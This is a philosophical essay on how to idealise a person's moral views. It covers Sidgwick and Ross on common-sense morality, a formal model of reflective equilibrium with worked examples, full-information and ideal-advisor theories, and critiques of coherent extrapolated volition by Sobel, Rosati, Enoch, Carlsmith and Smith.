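He insisted on reflection because a rule can feel obvious for bad reasons. People often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, although only custom decides what is polite. They also tend to mistake strong feelings and familiar sayings for moral insight.

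Sidgwick thought the duty to keep promises had the best chance of passing. Almost everyone accepts some qualifications once they are explained: both parties must have understood the promise in the same way, the person who received it can cancel it, and it can't override an earlier duty. Sidgwick compares this to the definition of a circle, which most people couldn't produce but would recognise as what they had always meant by "round".

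Conscientious people disagree about other qualifications, such as whether a promise binds someone who made it under threat or partly because of a lie. They also disagree about promises to the dead, who cannot release anyone, and about promises that would now burden the promiser far more than they would benefit the other person. Sidgwick imagines having promised a man something that turns out to be poison, which the man stubbornly believes is wholesome food. Nobody thinks one should hand it over, but common sense provides no clear standard for how great or how certain the harm must be to cancel a promise.

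People therefore generally agree that promises should be kept only while the rule remains vague, and they stop agreeing once it is precise enough to apply to hard cases. Sidgwick thought that people feel so confident of the rule because they haven't considered these cases. He reached similar conclusions about the other common rules, including the rule against lying, since most people allow some lies to children, invalids and robbers.

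Sidgwick concluded that common sense needs a further principle to settle its exceptions and conflicts, and he thought people already use one. When they argue about whether a rule applies, they tend to point to the good or harm that would follow. He also observed that the qualities people call virtues generally bring pleasure to those who have them or to others, and to that extent he called ordinary morality "at least unconsciously Utilitarian". Even without utilitarian theory, he wrote, it might be "perfectly adequate" to guide ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, though nobody could turn it into a system.

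Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that Sidgwick saw contradictions where there were none, because he lacked Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, one that holds other things being equal but that a stronger duty can outweigh. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and come across people badly hurt in an accident. You have a prima facie duty to keep the promise and another to help. A contradiction would arise only if you ought, all things considered, to do both. The promise still counts even when you rightly break it, since you should feel some regret and may owe your friend compensation.

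If Hurka is right, some apparent inconsistencies in ordinary morality are only competing duties. Dropping one of the two duties to make a person's views consistent would remove a duty she has good reason to keep. But the distinction does not help with the trolley problem, because the conflicting judgements there are all-things-considered verdicts. Hurka also grants that common sense has no exact rules for weighing duties, so Sidgwick's complaint about vagueness still applies.

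Hurka is equally critical of the step to utilitarianism. People take some account of consequences, but it doesn't follow that they care about nothing else. Sidgwick treated the duty to compensate people one has harmed as a simple application of the duty to promote happiness. On that view, a man who breaks his neighbour's fence could make up for it just as well by mending a stranger's, but few people believe this.

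In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross drew the opposite lesson to Sidgwick's from much the same material, putting fit with what people really think above simplicity. They disagreed less about what common sense contains than about how untidy a moral theory may be.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Reflective equilibrium doesn't require any rule to be self-evident. Beisbart and Brun (2024) explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference. On Goodman's view, we accept a rule because it fits the inferences we are willing to make, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rawls, who later brought the method into ethics, thought that Sidgwick had used a version of it. According to Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*,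 Singer instead reads Sidgwick as relying on self-evident truths.

A woman who wanted to apply the method to her own views would proceed as follows:

1. She sets aside judgements that she made in anger or in haste, or with something to gain.
2. She looks for principles that would yield the remaining judgements.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she changes whichever she is less sure of.
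4. She compares the revised principles with the revised judgements, and repeats the process until nothing more needs to change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls thought people have considered judgements at every level of generality. The base can therefore include "promises should be kept" as well as a verdict about one broken promise.

Philosophers disagree about what to do at the third step when a principle and a verdict seem equally secure. Lerner (2013) argues against trusting the principle by default, because people often accept universal statements that are false. Many people agree, for example, that all ducks lay eggs, though drakes do not. A woman who is confident that everyone must keep all promises may likewise be overlooking exceptions, and if so, her certainty that she needn't keep this one is better evidence of what she thinks.

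The narrow form of the method involves only judgements and principles. Norman Daniels developed the wide form in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), where a person has to fit together three things: her considered judgements, her principles, and background theories about such matters as what people are like and what morality is for. Daniels adds that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose a man thinks that women should not vote, and explains this by the principle that only people fit to govern should have political power. His views may be in narrow equilibrium. In the wide form, he also needs a theory of who is fit to govern, and if his only reason to think women unfit is his conviction that they shouldn't vote, the theory adds no support. (Evidence about women's abilities would add information as well as consistency, so it belongs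 partly to the next step of an extrapolation.)

### The method as arithmetic

The instruction to change whichever view is less secure is too vague for anyone to check whether a person has followed it. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) replaces it with a calculation for narrow reflective equilibrium. The model has a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, and a list of which sentences imply which. The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, which serve as her principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

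Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of theory and commitments is. If the pool contains N sentences, not counting negations, they are:

account = 1 − (d/N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/s)²

faithfulness = 1 − (r/N)²

Account measures how well the theory matches her commitments. The penalty d goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but she does not accept. Systematicity is higher when a few principles, p, have a large content of s sentences. Faithfulness measures how much of her original view survives, with r the number of original commitments that she has dropped or reversed. The total score is

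Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness,

where the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1.

The person starts with her commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest score, and alternates until neither changes. The score never falls and the pool is finite, so the process always stops. It can stop short of the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

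Consider a woman who accepts five sentences about promises:

- Every promise is binding, whatever happens.
- A man who promised to return a ladder today must do so, though he would rather keep it.
- A man who promised to repay a loan this week must do so, though the lender will not miss the money.
- One may break a promise to meet a friend in order to help people injured in an accident.
- One may break a promise made at gunpoint.

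The general rule implies the verdicts about the ladder and the loan but contradicts the verdicts about the accident and the gunman. She can become consistent by keeping the rule and reversing the last two verdicts. Account and systematicity are then both 1, and faithfulness is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84.

Alternatively, she can reject the rule and keep all four verdicts. This changes only one commitment, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96, and account is again 1. But she now has four separate principles, which imply five sentences (the principles themselves and the denial of the rule), so systematicity falls to 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64.

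| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Keep the rule and reverse two verdicts | Reject the rule and keep four verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.984 | 0.798 |
| 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.944 | 0.968 |

Beisbart and colleagues use the weights in the first row for their own examples. With those weights, the woman concludes that she must keep her appointment and leave the injured people in the road. With the weights in the second row, which are closer to Ross's preference for fit over simplicity, she gives up the rule. The higher-scoring option in each row is also the best of all possible combinations, and the alternating process reaches it.

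The conflict is partly due to a poor choice of rules. Suppose someone adds to the pool the rule that a promise is binding unless it was extracted by force or something far more urgent is at stake. This rule implies all four verdicts and contradicts only the old rule. Adopting it scores about 0.997 with the first weights and 0.990 with the second, higher than any alternative in both cases, so the choice no longer depends on which weights are used. But the model has no way to generate the better rule. She has to think of it or have someone suggest it to her, and people who seldom reason about ethics may be less likely to think of it.

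### Whether different starting points lead to the same end

Beisbart and colleagues tried four sets of initial commitments, drawn from seven sentences and their negations. Three sets led to the same final view, including one that contained a contradiction. The fourth was evenly balanced between two incompatible principles, and chance decided which one the process ended with.

They then ran the process from 500 random starting points. In 95 per cent of runs, it reached a combination with the highest possible score. In three-quarters of these, the final theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the process reached a highest-scoring combination 88 per cent of the time. The process therefore usually finds a best view for someone with a given starting point. People with different starting points might still end with different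 views, because the best score depends partly on faithfulness to where each person began.

Later work gives little reason to expect that they would. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. The results depended too heavily on details such as the weights and the size of the pool to support a general conclusion about how well any version performs. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every member of a community is certain to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a few equilibria, even with many constraints on how its members deliberate.

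The method can give a person a definite and consistent view even if her opinions contradict each other. But that view depends on a set of weights and a list of available principles as well as her opinions, and on chance where two results are equally good. The incoherence objection is right that her contradictory opinions alone may not determine the answer.

### How untrained people revise their views

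Haidt's work suggests that people who have never heard of reflective equilibrium seldom revise their opinions in anything like this way. In a 2001 passage that Stanley (2019) quotes, Haidt claims that moral reasoning is usually "a post hoc construction", which people produce after reaching a judgement. If so, someone who notices a conflict will tend to look for an excuse rather than change her mind.

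Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give a more hopeful account in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), based on a common kind of argument they call consistency reasoning. Someone points out that a person has judged two similar cases differently, and she must either find a morally relevant difference between them or change one of her judgements. A son might make this argument to his mother if she punishes him for hitting his sister but laughs when his sister hits him. Neither of them has to state a principle. She only has to see that the cases are alike and feel uncomfortable about treating them differently.

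This differs from reflective equilibrium, which asks people to formulate principles and test them, but it removes some of the same contradictions. It also fits the finding in *Fallible but improvable* that people become more consistent when they see two cases together. It requires Haidt to be wrong about how firmly people hold to their first judgement when someone else challenges it, but he can still be right about how they reach that judgement.

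People sometimes revise their principles too. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) reports two experiments on a utilitarian principle that participants otherwise strongly endorsed. The participants considered a dilemma in which the principle calls for an act that the overwhelming majority of people judge inappropriate. After rejecting the act, they endorsed the principle less strongly than before, and still did several hours later.

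In this experiment, people treated the verdict as more secure than the principle, as Lerner recommends. But the dilemma may have clarified their view rather than changed it. They may have agreed with the principle at first because they had not thought of cases like this one, which is how Sidgwick explained people's confidence that everyone ought to keep promises. Endorsing a principle less strongly is also only part of revising it. Someone who now doubts that one should always save the most lives, but has no idea when one shouldn't, still lacks a better principle.

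The revision may also depend on which case comes first, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases influences which principles people accept. Someone who first considers a case where the principle gives an attractive answer might hold on to it more firmly when they meet a counterexample. Two people with the same opinions, reasoning habits and list of cases could then end up with different views.

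### Bad starting judgements

Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that the method may only rearrange a person's prejudices. Fitting her convictions together doesn't make them credible if they weren't already, just as a coherent plot doesn't make a novel true. Singer similarly suspects that many moral intuitions are relics of old religions and social conditions that no longer exist. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), imagine someone who sincerely and calmly judges that people ought occasionally to kill at random. He could follow the method correctly and arrive at a principle in favour of random killing, but few of us would call his view reasonable.

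The formal model gives a similar result in the more realistic case of the man who believes in a duty to return runaway slaves but finds that he cannot do it. Suppose he accepts a general rule that slaves must go back to their owners, three verdicts that follow from it, and one merciful verdict that contradicts it. With the first set of weights from the promise example, keeping the rule and reversing the merciful verdict scores 0.996, against 0.798 for rejecting the rule and keeping all four verdicts. With the second set, the scores are 0.986 and 0.968. Because four of his five commitments support slavery, the model makes him consistent under both sets of weights by removing the merciful verdict, the best thing in his moral outlook.

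One reply is that the model counts every commitment equally. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say one could easily give more weight to commitments the person holds more firmly. The merciful verdict could then survive if the man is much surer of it than of the rule. This helps people whose decent convictions are also their strongest, but a man who feels no mercy would still end up with a consistent defence of slavery.

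Defenders of the wide form have a better reply, because it lets the man ask where his convictions came from. He might realise that he approves of slavery mainly because his family lives off it. But *Debunking Moral Beliefs* points out that arguments about where a belief came from show it to be unjustified rather than false, so the proper response is to suspend judgement. The man would lose his reason for thinking that slaves must go back, but he would not yet have a reason to think that they should go free. For that, he needs some other conviction, such as that nobody may treat a person as a tool, and Kelly and McGrath's imaginary killer may have no such conviction.

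Defenders can also ask what the critics would use instead, since any argument about ethics needs starting premises. Sidgwick hoped to rely on a few principles that pass his tests. Hurka replies that these principles seem obvious only when they mean that one should promote happiness other things being equal. In that form they are too weak to establish utilitarianism, and the stronger version isn't obvious or widely accepted. So a critic who appeals to self-evident principles also has to trust some moral convictions that other people doubt.

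This reply shows that bad starting points are a problem for everyone, but it doesn't improve the result of starting from one. The method can improve a mostly sound set of judgements but isn't guaranteed to improve a mostly rotten one. Brandt also thought it kept people too close to their original views. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight is given to faithfulness to those views. That is true, but reducing the weight would not have helped the runaway slave.

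Bad starting judgements are therefore a serious difficulty for a theory that uses extrapolation to define what is right, but they do not support the claim that extrapolation has no definite result. The views of the man with a thoroughly consistent defence of slavery are easier to extrapolate than most people's, and the result would describe him accurately, even though nobody should treat it as a standard.

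### How much of the result is the person's own

If a person's views could reach several equilibria, a theorist can still use the judgements that all the equilibria share. In the promise example, the woman keeps her verdicts about the ladder and the loan with either set of weights. In practice the equilibria will often share more than this, since the example contains little besides the conflict. But the shared judgements don't cover the accident or the gunman, the cases where she needs guidance. They also fall short of the substantial agreement that Jackson and Pettit hope for.

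Alternatively, a theorist could choose one equilibrium by fixing the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider making particular weights part of the method, letting them vary with the subject, or leaving them to the person. If a philosopher who loves simple theories sets the weights, the woman may come to believe that a promise to a gunman is binding, although nothing in her own opinions favoured a simple theory over her verdicts. It would be misleading to tell her that she thought this all along.

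Leaving the weights to her avoids this, but most people have never considered how much simplicity matters in a moral theory. A theorist could infer her weights from how she responds when someone points out a conflict. If she reacted like the participants in Horne and colleagues' experiments, she would keep her verdict about the gunman and give up the rule. The theorist could also offer her the improved rule and ask whether it expresses what she meant.

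Her answer would then be much more her own than one calculated from a philosopher's weights. But it would still partly depend on which conflicts the theorist chose to show her, and in what order. One safeguard is to present the same conflicts in several orders to people with similar views, and to rely only on the revisions that most of them make in every order. If the woman's verdict about the gunman stays the same in every order but her verdict about a promise to the dead does not, the theorist has reason to include the first in her extrapolated view and leave the second open.

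## What a person would think if better informed

A view can be fully consistent and still rest on a false belief. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged but loses the wish when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The spectator never contradicted himself, because his wish followed from wanting the accused to hang and believing that this man was the accused.

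The man who approves of blood revenge because he thinks it deters killing also has views that already fit together, so narrow reflective equilibrium leaves them unchanged. In one way he is worse off than someone whose opinions conflict, since a conflict gives a person a reason to reconsider. He needs evidence about the effects of feuds, and idealising his views means working out what he would think if he had it.

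### Observers and advisors

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth defined moral words by the reactions of an imaginary "ideal observer". On his account, an act is right, roughly, if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly at once, has no personal interests or attachments, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth excluded moral knowledge because it would be circular to define "right" by the reactions of someone who already knew which acts were right.

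The ideal observer is an imaginary judge rather than an improved version of any particular person. Argle and Bargle would therefore consult the same judge about euthanasia, which gives them a common subject to disagree about. But normal people differ in how readily they feel pity, so two ideal observers might react differently. If one approved of euthanasia and the other disapproved, ideal observers would neither all approve nor all disapprove, and euthanasia would be neither right nor wrong.

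In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear this way. The therapist's values are supposed to have no influence, because the treatment uses only facts and logic. A cruel desire therefore counts as rational if it survives. Vividness may also change a desire by itself. A woman who kept vividly picturing a surgeon's incisions might stop wanting an operation she needs, although she had learnt nothing against it.

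Let A be the actual person, and A⁺ the same person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Railton asks what A⁺ would want A to want. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, show why a simpler theory fails, on which something is good for A if A⁺ would want it. If A wants to go to the cinema, it is good for A to look up when the film starts. A⁺ already knows and has no wish to look it up, so the simpler theory implies that looking it up does A no good.

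Railton therefore asks what A⁺ would want A to want if A⁺ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A⁺ would certainly want A to look up the time. The change also matters when A has weaknesses that A⁺ does not share. If the woman who condemns meat had perfect self-control, she could walk past the pie counter every evening. But her improved self would advise her, as she is, to go home by another street.

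### The four improvements in CEV

CEV describes the improved person in four clauses. To have "known more" is to have true beliefs where one had false beliefs or none, and under this clause Fred gets box B. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes how a machine might apply the clause to a man who is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. The machine first builds a model that predicts the man's choices, including the choice to drink the bleach. It then separates what he ultimately wants from what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that he will ask for water. This method depends on separating the man's values from his errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can do this from behaviour alone.

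A person who "thought faster" would have more time to think and, in Yudkowsky's deliberately loose usage, a better brain. He imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. She wants the banana throughout, so the extra thought improves only her method. But in the later version of the clause given on Arbital, people also consider all the arguments, including moral ones, which can change what a person wants.

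The clause "were more the people we wished we were" would change people's characters. It removes Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred hopes to outgrow hatred. Yudkowsky distinguishes what is human from what is "humane", meaning what humans wish they were. But not everyone wishes to be kinder. The man who believes he has a duty to return runaway slaves, and finds he can't do it, may wish he were sterner. The clause would then remove his mercy, and only better information or better arguments could preserve it.

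The last clause, "had grown up farther together", adds the influence of other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone, because real people change through contact with each other, and some of that contact makes them nicer. The extrapolation may leave out influences that people would not want, such as the most gripping trash television. This clause weakens the claim that the result is the person's own view more than the other three do. The avenger might become more vengeful after imaginary decades among his own relatives, but less vengeful after the same time among the rival family. Although CEV includes everybody, someone still has to work out who would meet whom, and the result could depend on that.

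### Trusting warnings more than demands

These improvements can make a person's wishes more or less predictable. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of a wish "spread", one of three measures of trouble that he describes as ad hoc. Spread can go down, as when someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. It can also go up, because someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may be unsure about thousands of later decisions that depend on it.

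A person's wishes can remain muddled, or self-contradictory, however much he learns. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that box A might be empty or to say what should happen if it is, but would be indignant to find it empty. No box will satisfy him, and his wish is muddled even though his reaction is easy to predict. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses the more familiar case of a person who would prefer to be single if he married and to be married if he stayed single.

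Distance is how difficult it would be to explain a result to the person as he is now, and it depends partly on what people are used to. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance, but suspects that people would consider it a short distance if they routinely modified their own minds.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Fred's remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it would be a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake.

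He explains the difference by how many possible futures each instruction rules out. Sparing cheesecakes leaves people free to do almost anything else, but filling their lives with cheesecake leaves them little freedom. Demands for a specific future therefore need more agreement and predictability than warnings against one, and they lose force faster as distance, muddle and spread increase. Rewording a demand as a prohibition makes no difference, because "never do anything except eat cheesecake" rules out just as many futures.

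An 80 per cent chance of an enormous good is worth a great deal, so expected value alone would not justify this caution. A better justification is that nobody can check where the 80 per cent came from, and people who have spared their cheesecakes can still eat them later if they come to see why they should. This argument assumes that waiting does little harm, but a mistaken warning against abolishing slavery would have kept people enslaved while others deliberated.

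Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay. He came to think they were better suited to a world people might like to live in than to the starting procedure, where requiring wide agreement could make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to correct.

### Whether one mind could know enough

A person seems to need more than a list of facts to compare two lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, uses this to argue that no theory can define a person's good by what she would want if fully informed. He claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has been a film star can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never imagined leaving.

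Sobel thinks the advisor's best hope is to live one life, forget it, live the next, and so on, then recover all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering the villager's contentment, when she also has a film star's tastes and a hundred other sets of memories, may be nothing like being content in the village. The process might also drive her mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but an advisor who could stay sane through all this might be too different from the original woman to speak for her.

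Sobel has two further objections. The first is that people's outlooks change, so a woman has one improved self for her outlook at twenty and another for her outlook at sixty, and they may give different advice. The second is that an advisor who is used to perfection might conclude that the actual woman would be better off dead, much as someone might despair at the thought of living with severe brain damage because of what he would have lost. Yudkowsky replies to the second objection that people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. This tendency produces circular preferences, so an extrapolation would have to remove it anyway. The advisor would then judge the woman's life by what it contains, and no longer as a loss compared with her own.

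Rosati doubts that anyone could have a "bird's-eye" view of all her possible lives. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A timid woman and a bold one would experience the same sea voyage differently, and nobody can be both at once. An advisor comparing these lives needs some character to prefer anything, but any character will let her appreciate some lives and not others.

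Rosati also questions the advisor's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an informed self with new concerns might recommend something the actual person does not care about. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related remark that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For instance, someone with endless time and every talent might not understand why having given up medicine matters so much to a musician.

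Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against Rosati's worry that they ignore a person's ideals about who she should be. He counts these ideals among her present motivations, so her fully informed advisor starts with them. This helps if she already has such ideals, but it does not show that one mind could appreciate every life open to her.

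Muehlhauser and Williamson think much of this matters less for CEV. A definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, but CEV only has to help a machine find out reasonably accurately what is good for her. They suggest simulating many versions of the woman, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would then vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, an idea taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Her twenty-year-old and sixty-year-old selves would both have a say, and no single version of her would have to live and remember a hundred lives.

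They admit that the parliament may not answer the objection about being better off dead, and that no member could compare all the lives, because none has lived them all. If most possible lives would drive the woman mad, most of the randomly selected members could be mad when they vote. A commenter adds that if a vote does not settle how to compare the well-being of different people, it is unclear why a vote should settle it for different versions of one person. The parliament makes the extrapolation possible partly by adding rules about membership and voting that the woman never chose.

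Yudkowsky also challenges Sobel's claim that the way to judge a life is to live it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an extrapolation to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the addict's life by his present values. That seems right for heroin but less obviously right for parenthood or religious faith, which outsiders may underrate because they have only their present values to go by.

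Improvements can also be partial. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that an extrapolated self is what the person would become after certain changes, and need not be ideal. The avenger can correct his view about deterrence by learning what happens after revenge killings, without living every possible life. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are therefore much stronger against a best possible advisor than against a better-informed one. But anyone who requires less than full information has to decide which information is relevant and when the person has enough.

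### The order of the arguments

Suppose a woman's credence that she has a duty to help strangers is 0.5, meaning she thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Argument A supports the duty and would raise her credence by 0.3, but she listens to it only if her credence is at least 0.5 at the time. Argument B opposes the duty and always lowers her credence by 0.2.

| Order | At the start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
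|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If she hears the same two arguments in one order, she ends up thinking that she probably has the duty, and if she hears them in the other order, she ends up thinking that she probably doesn't. She never contradicts herself, so an extrapolation can have no definite result even when the person is perfectly consistent.

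The order matters here because she dismisses A once she doubts its conclusion. Suppose instead that she always listens, and that each argument multiplies her odds by a fixed amount, A by 4 and B by 3/8. She starts with odds of 1 to 1, so in either order she ends with

1 × 4 × 3/8 = 1.5,

which is a credence of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Requiring her to give every argument a fair hearing would therefore remove the problem in this example.

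But someone has to decide that her refusal to listen is a fault. People often have good reason to stop listening, such as when they hear yet another argument that the Earth is flat, and most of us would not want our improved selves to listen very patiently to arguments for random killing. Also, few real influences on people's values have a fixed weight. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. The same books might have meant less to him if he had met someone else first.

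Whoever chooses the order of the arguments can sometimes choose the conclusion. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a programmer who wanted the woman to accept a duty to strangers could search for an order that led her to accept it. The woman could choose the order herself, but she has little basis for choosing before she hears the arguments, and if she already knows where each order leads, she is in effect choosing the conclusion. Averaging the two results gives 0.45, a credence she would not hold in either case. The extrapolator could instead report both results as spread and leave the question open, which is honest but would not help her decide whether to send money abroad.

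### Why improve a view that makes things right?

David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). To find out the time, people rely on someone who is sober and can see a good clock clearly, because she is more likely to be right about a fact that doesn't depend on what she thinks. But many theorists who idealise people's attitudes believe that a better-placed judge's attitudes are what make something valuable, and that there is no independent fact about value for her to detect. They can't justify improving her attitudes by saying that it makes them more accurate, so Enoch asks what other reason they have for doing it.

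One reason to idealise is that otherwise nobody could be wrong about morality. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if wrongness for a person were nothing more than his disapproval, moral progress would be impossible and reflection pointless. Arbital adds that taking a pill that makes people approve of secretly murdering children should not make the murders right. It therefore ties the meaning of "right" to an extrapolation from the speaker's actual mind, so a man who takes the pill comes to want something other than what is right. These arguments show why a theorist would like to idealise, but Enoch can still object that the theorist adds idealisation to get the answers we want, without explaining why a view that attitudes create value should need it.

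Sobel rejects full information as a complete account of well-being, but he defends some idealising against Enoch. He replies, roughly, that an attitude should count only if it responds to the thing as it really is. The man who mistakes bleach for water wants water, so his wish gives the bleach no value. Enoch was not persuaded and answered with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. I think Sobel's reply gives good reason to correct false beliefs about the options, but much less reason to make people calmer, kinder or more intelligent.

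Another reply compares value with colour. Even if being red just means looking red to people, it makes sense to specify people with normal eyesight in daylight. But those conditions are close to the ones people usually live in, whereas nobody has ever been fully informed. James Griffin avoids this difficulty. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reports his view that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. Better information then has an obvious purpose, but the good no longer comes from people's desires.

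Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many purposes idealisation can serve. In CEV, for example, it need not define anything. A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism*, an online post about Sobel's paper, quotes Enoch's objection and doubts how far it applies to CEV. Someone who builds a machine to act for other people has a plain reason to correct their wishes, because those people would otherwise regret the results. People can also want their wishes corrected, and Yudkowsky asks for each person to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The machine would check whether Fred wants a particular desire of his to count before working out what he wants.

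### Which improvements count

This appeal to people's own wishes is one of three ways Carlsmith considers for choosing the improvements, and he finds problems with all three. He is discussing the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value, a view he had been inclined to accept.

Carlsmith first considers full information, which seems to involve no value judgement. But a being who knew everything would be nothing like a well-read human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns he cannot explain to the original Carlsmith. The larger self says this is a bit like happiness, though nothing in that world is conscious. He also says it would be a terrible mistake for the original to make a world of happy puppies instead. Full information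 also doesn't resolve conflicts between values. If a person can't work out from facts alone how much simplicity should matter in a moral theory, learning more facts won't help.

Some information changes people in ways that are hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad reasoning, would turn him into an egoist. He regards this change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would regard it as insight. He already knows what the book would do to him, so learning more about its effects would not help him decide whether his idealised self should have read it.

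The altruist could leave out the book and appeal to his present wishes about how to improve. But those wishes may conflict with each other, and it is unclear why they should take priority over his other wishes. They would also be beyond correction, yet someone may endorse a method of reflection, discover that it would make him give up something he cherishes, and reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. Others might choose a method that protects their false beliefs forever.

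If the altruist instead lets his improved self choose the improvements, his reasoning is circular, because he must first decide which improved self to ask. Requiring the improved self to approve of how he came about does not help, because the egoist is glad that he read the novel, and a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may be just as glad that he was brainwashed.

Carlsmith thinks it possible that all sensible methods would eventually lead a person to the same values, but he would not assume it. He is more sympathetic to tolerating some vagueness, just as we accept that some men are bald although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. He ultimately thinks that people must sometimes decide what to value, with no improved self whose verdict they are bound to accept. They can still use such selves as advisors. The one Carlsmith trusts most is a "ghost" of himself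 that can travel anywhere and take as long as it likes but is not much cleverer than he is.

This advice is more useful to someone deciding how to live than to a theorist who wants the extrapolation to fix what is right. If a person's own choice settles which improved self counts, there was no settled answer before he chose. But the different selves may agree on much. None of Carlsmith's plausible improved selves wants to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks, so he can call those things mistakes without choosing among the selves. Every plausible way of improving the avenger might correct his belief about deterrence, but he might still have to decide for himself whether his brother's killer deserves to die.

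## Whether many people's improved views would agree

Even if everyone in a village stopped believing that revenge deters murder, they could still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die. Someone who wants a single moral standard for the village must then show that improving the villagers' views further would lead them to agree, or find a way to combine views that still differ.

How much agreement a theory needs depends on its purpose. Michael Smith's account of value needs complete agreement among ideally rational people. Jackson and Pettit hope for substantial agreement but could accept several mature moralities. CEV needs only enough agreement for a machine to act on.

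### Smith's argument and his second thoughts

Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people's improved views would converge. He restates the argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) and explains why he no longer accepts it.

Smith thought that people can criticise intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, for instance when those desires do not fit together. But two people's desires could survive all such criticism and still differ. If what is desirable then varied from person to person, morality would be relative, and Smith believed that ordinary people think it is not. He therefore proposed that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond criticism would want it.

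"Everyone" here includes every possible reasoner. If all living humans happened to want only pleasure, they would agree by accident, and creatures who wanted something else would have a different morality.

Smith gave this argument for expecting agreement:

1. When rational people come to believe that something is desirable, they come to want it.
2. Arguments about what is desirable get better over time, and people lose confidence in claims that no argument supports.
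3. As religious thinking declines and critical thinking improves, more people will reason under good conditions.
4. So people's beliefs about what is desirable will come to agree, and their desires will too.

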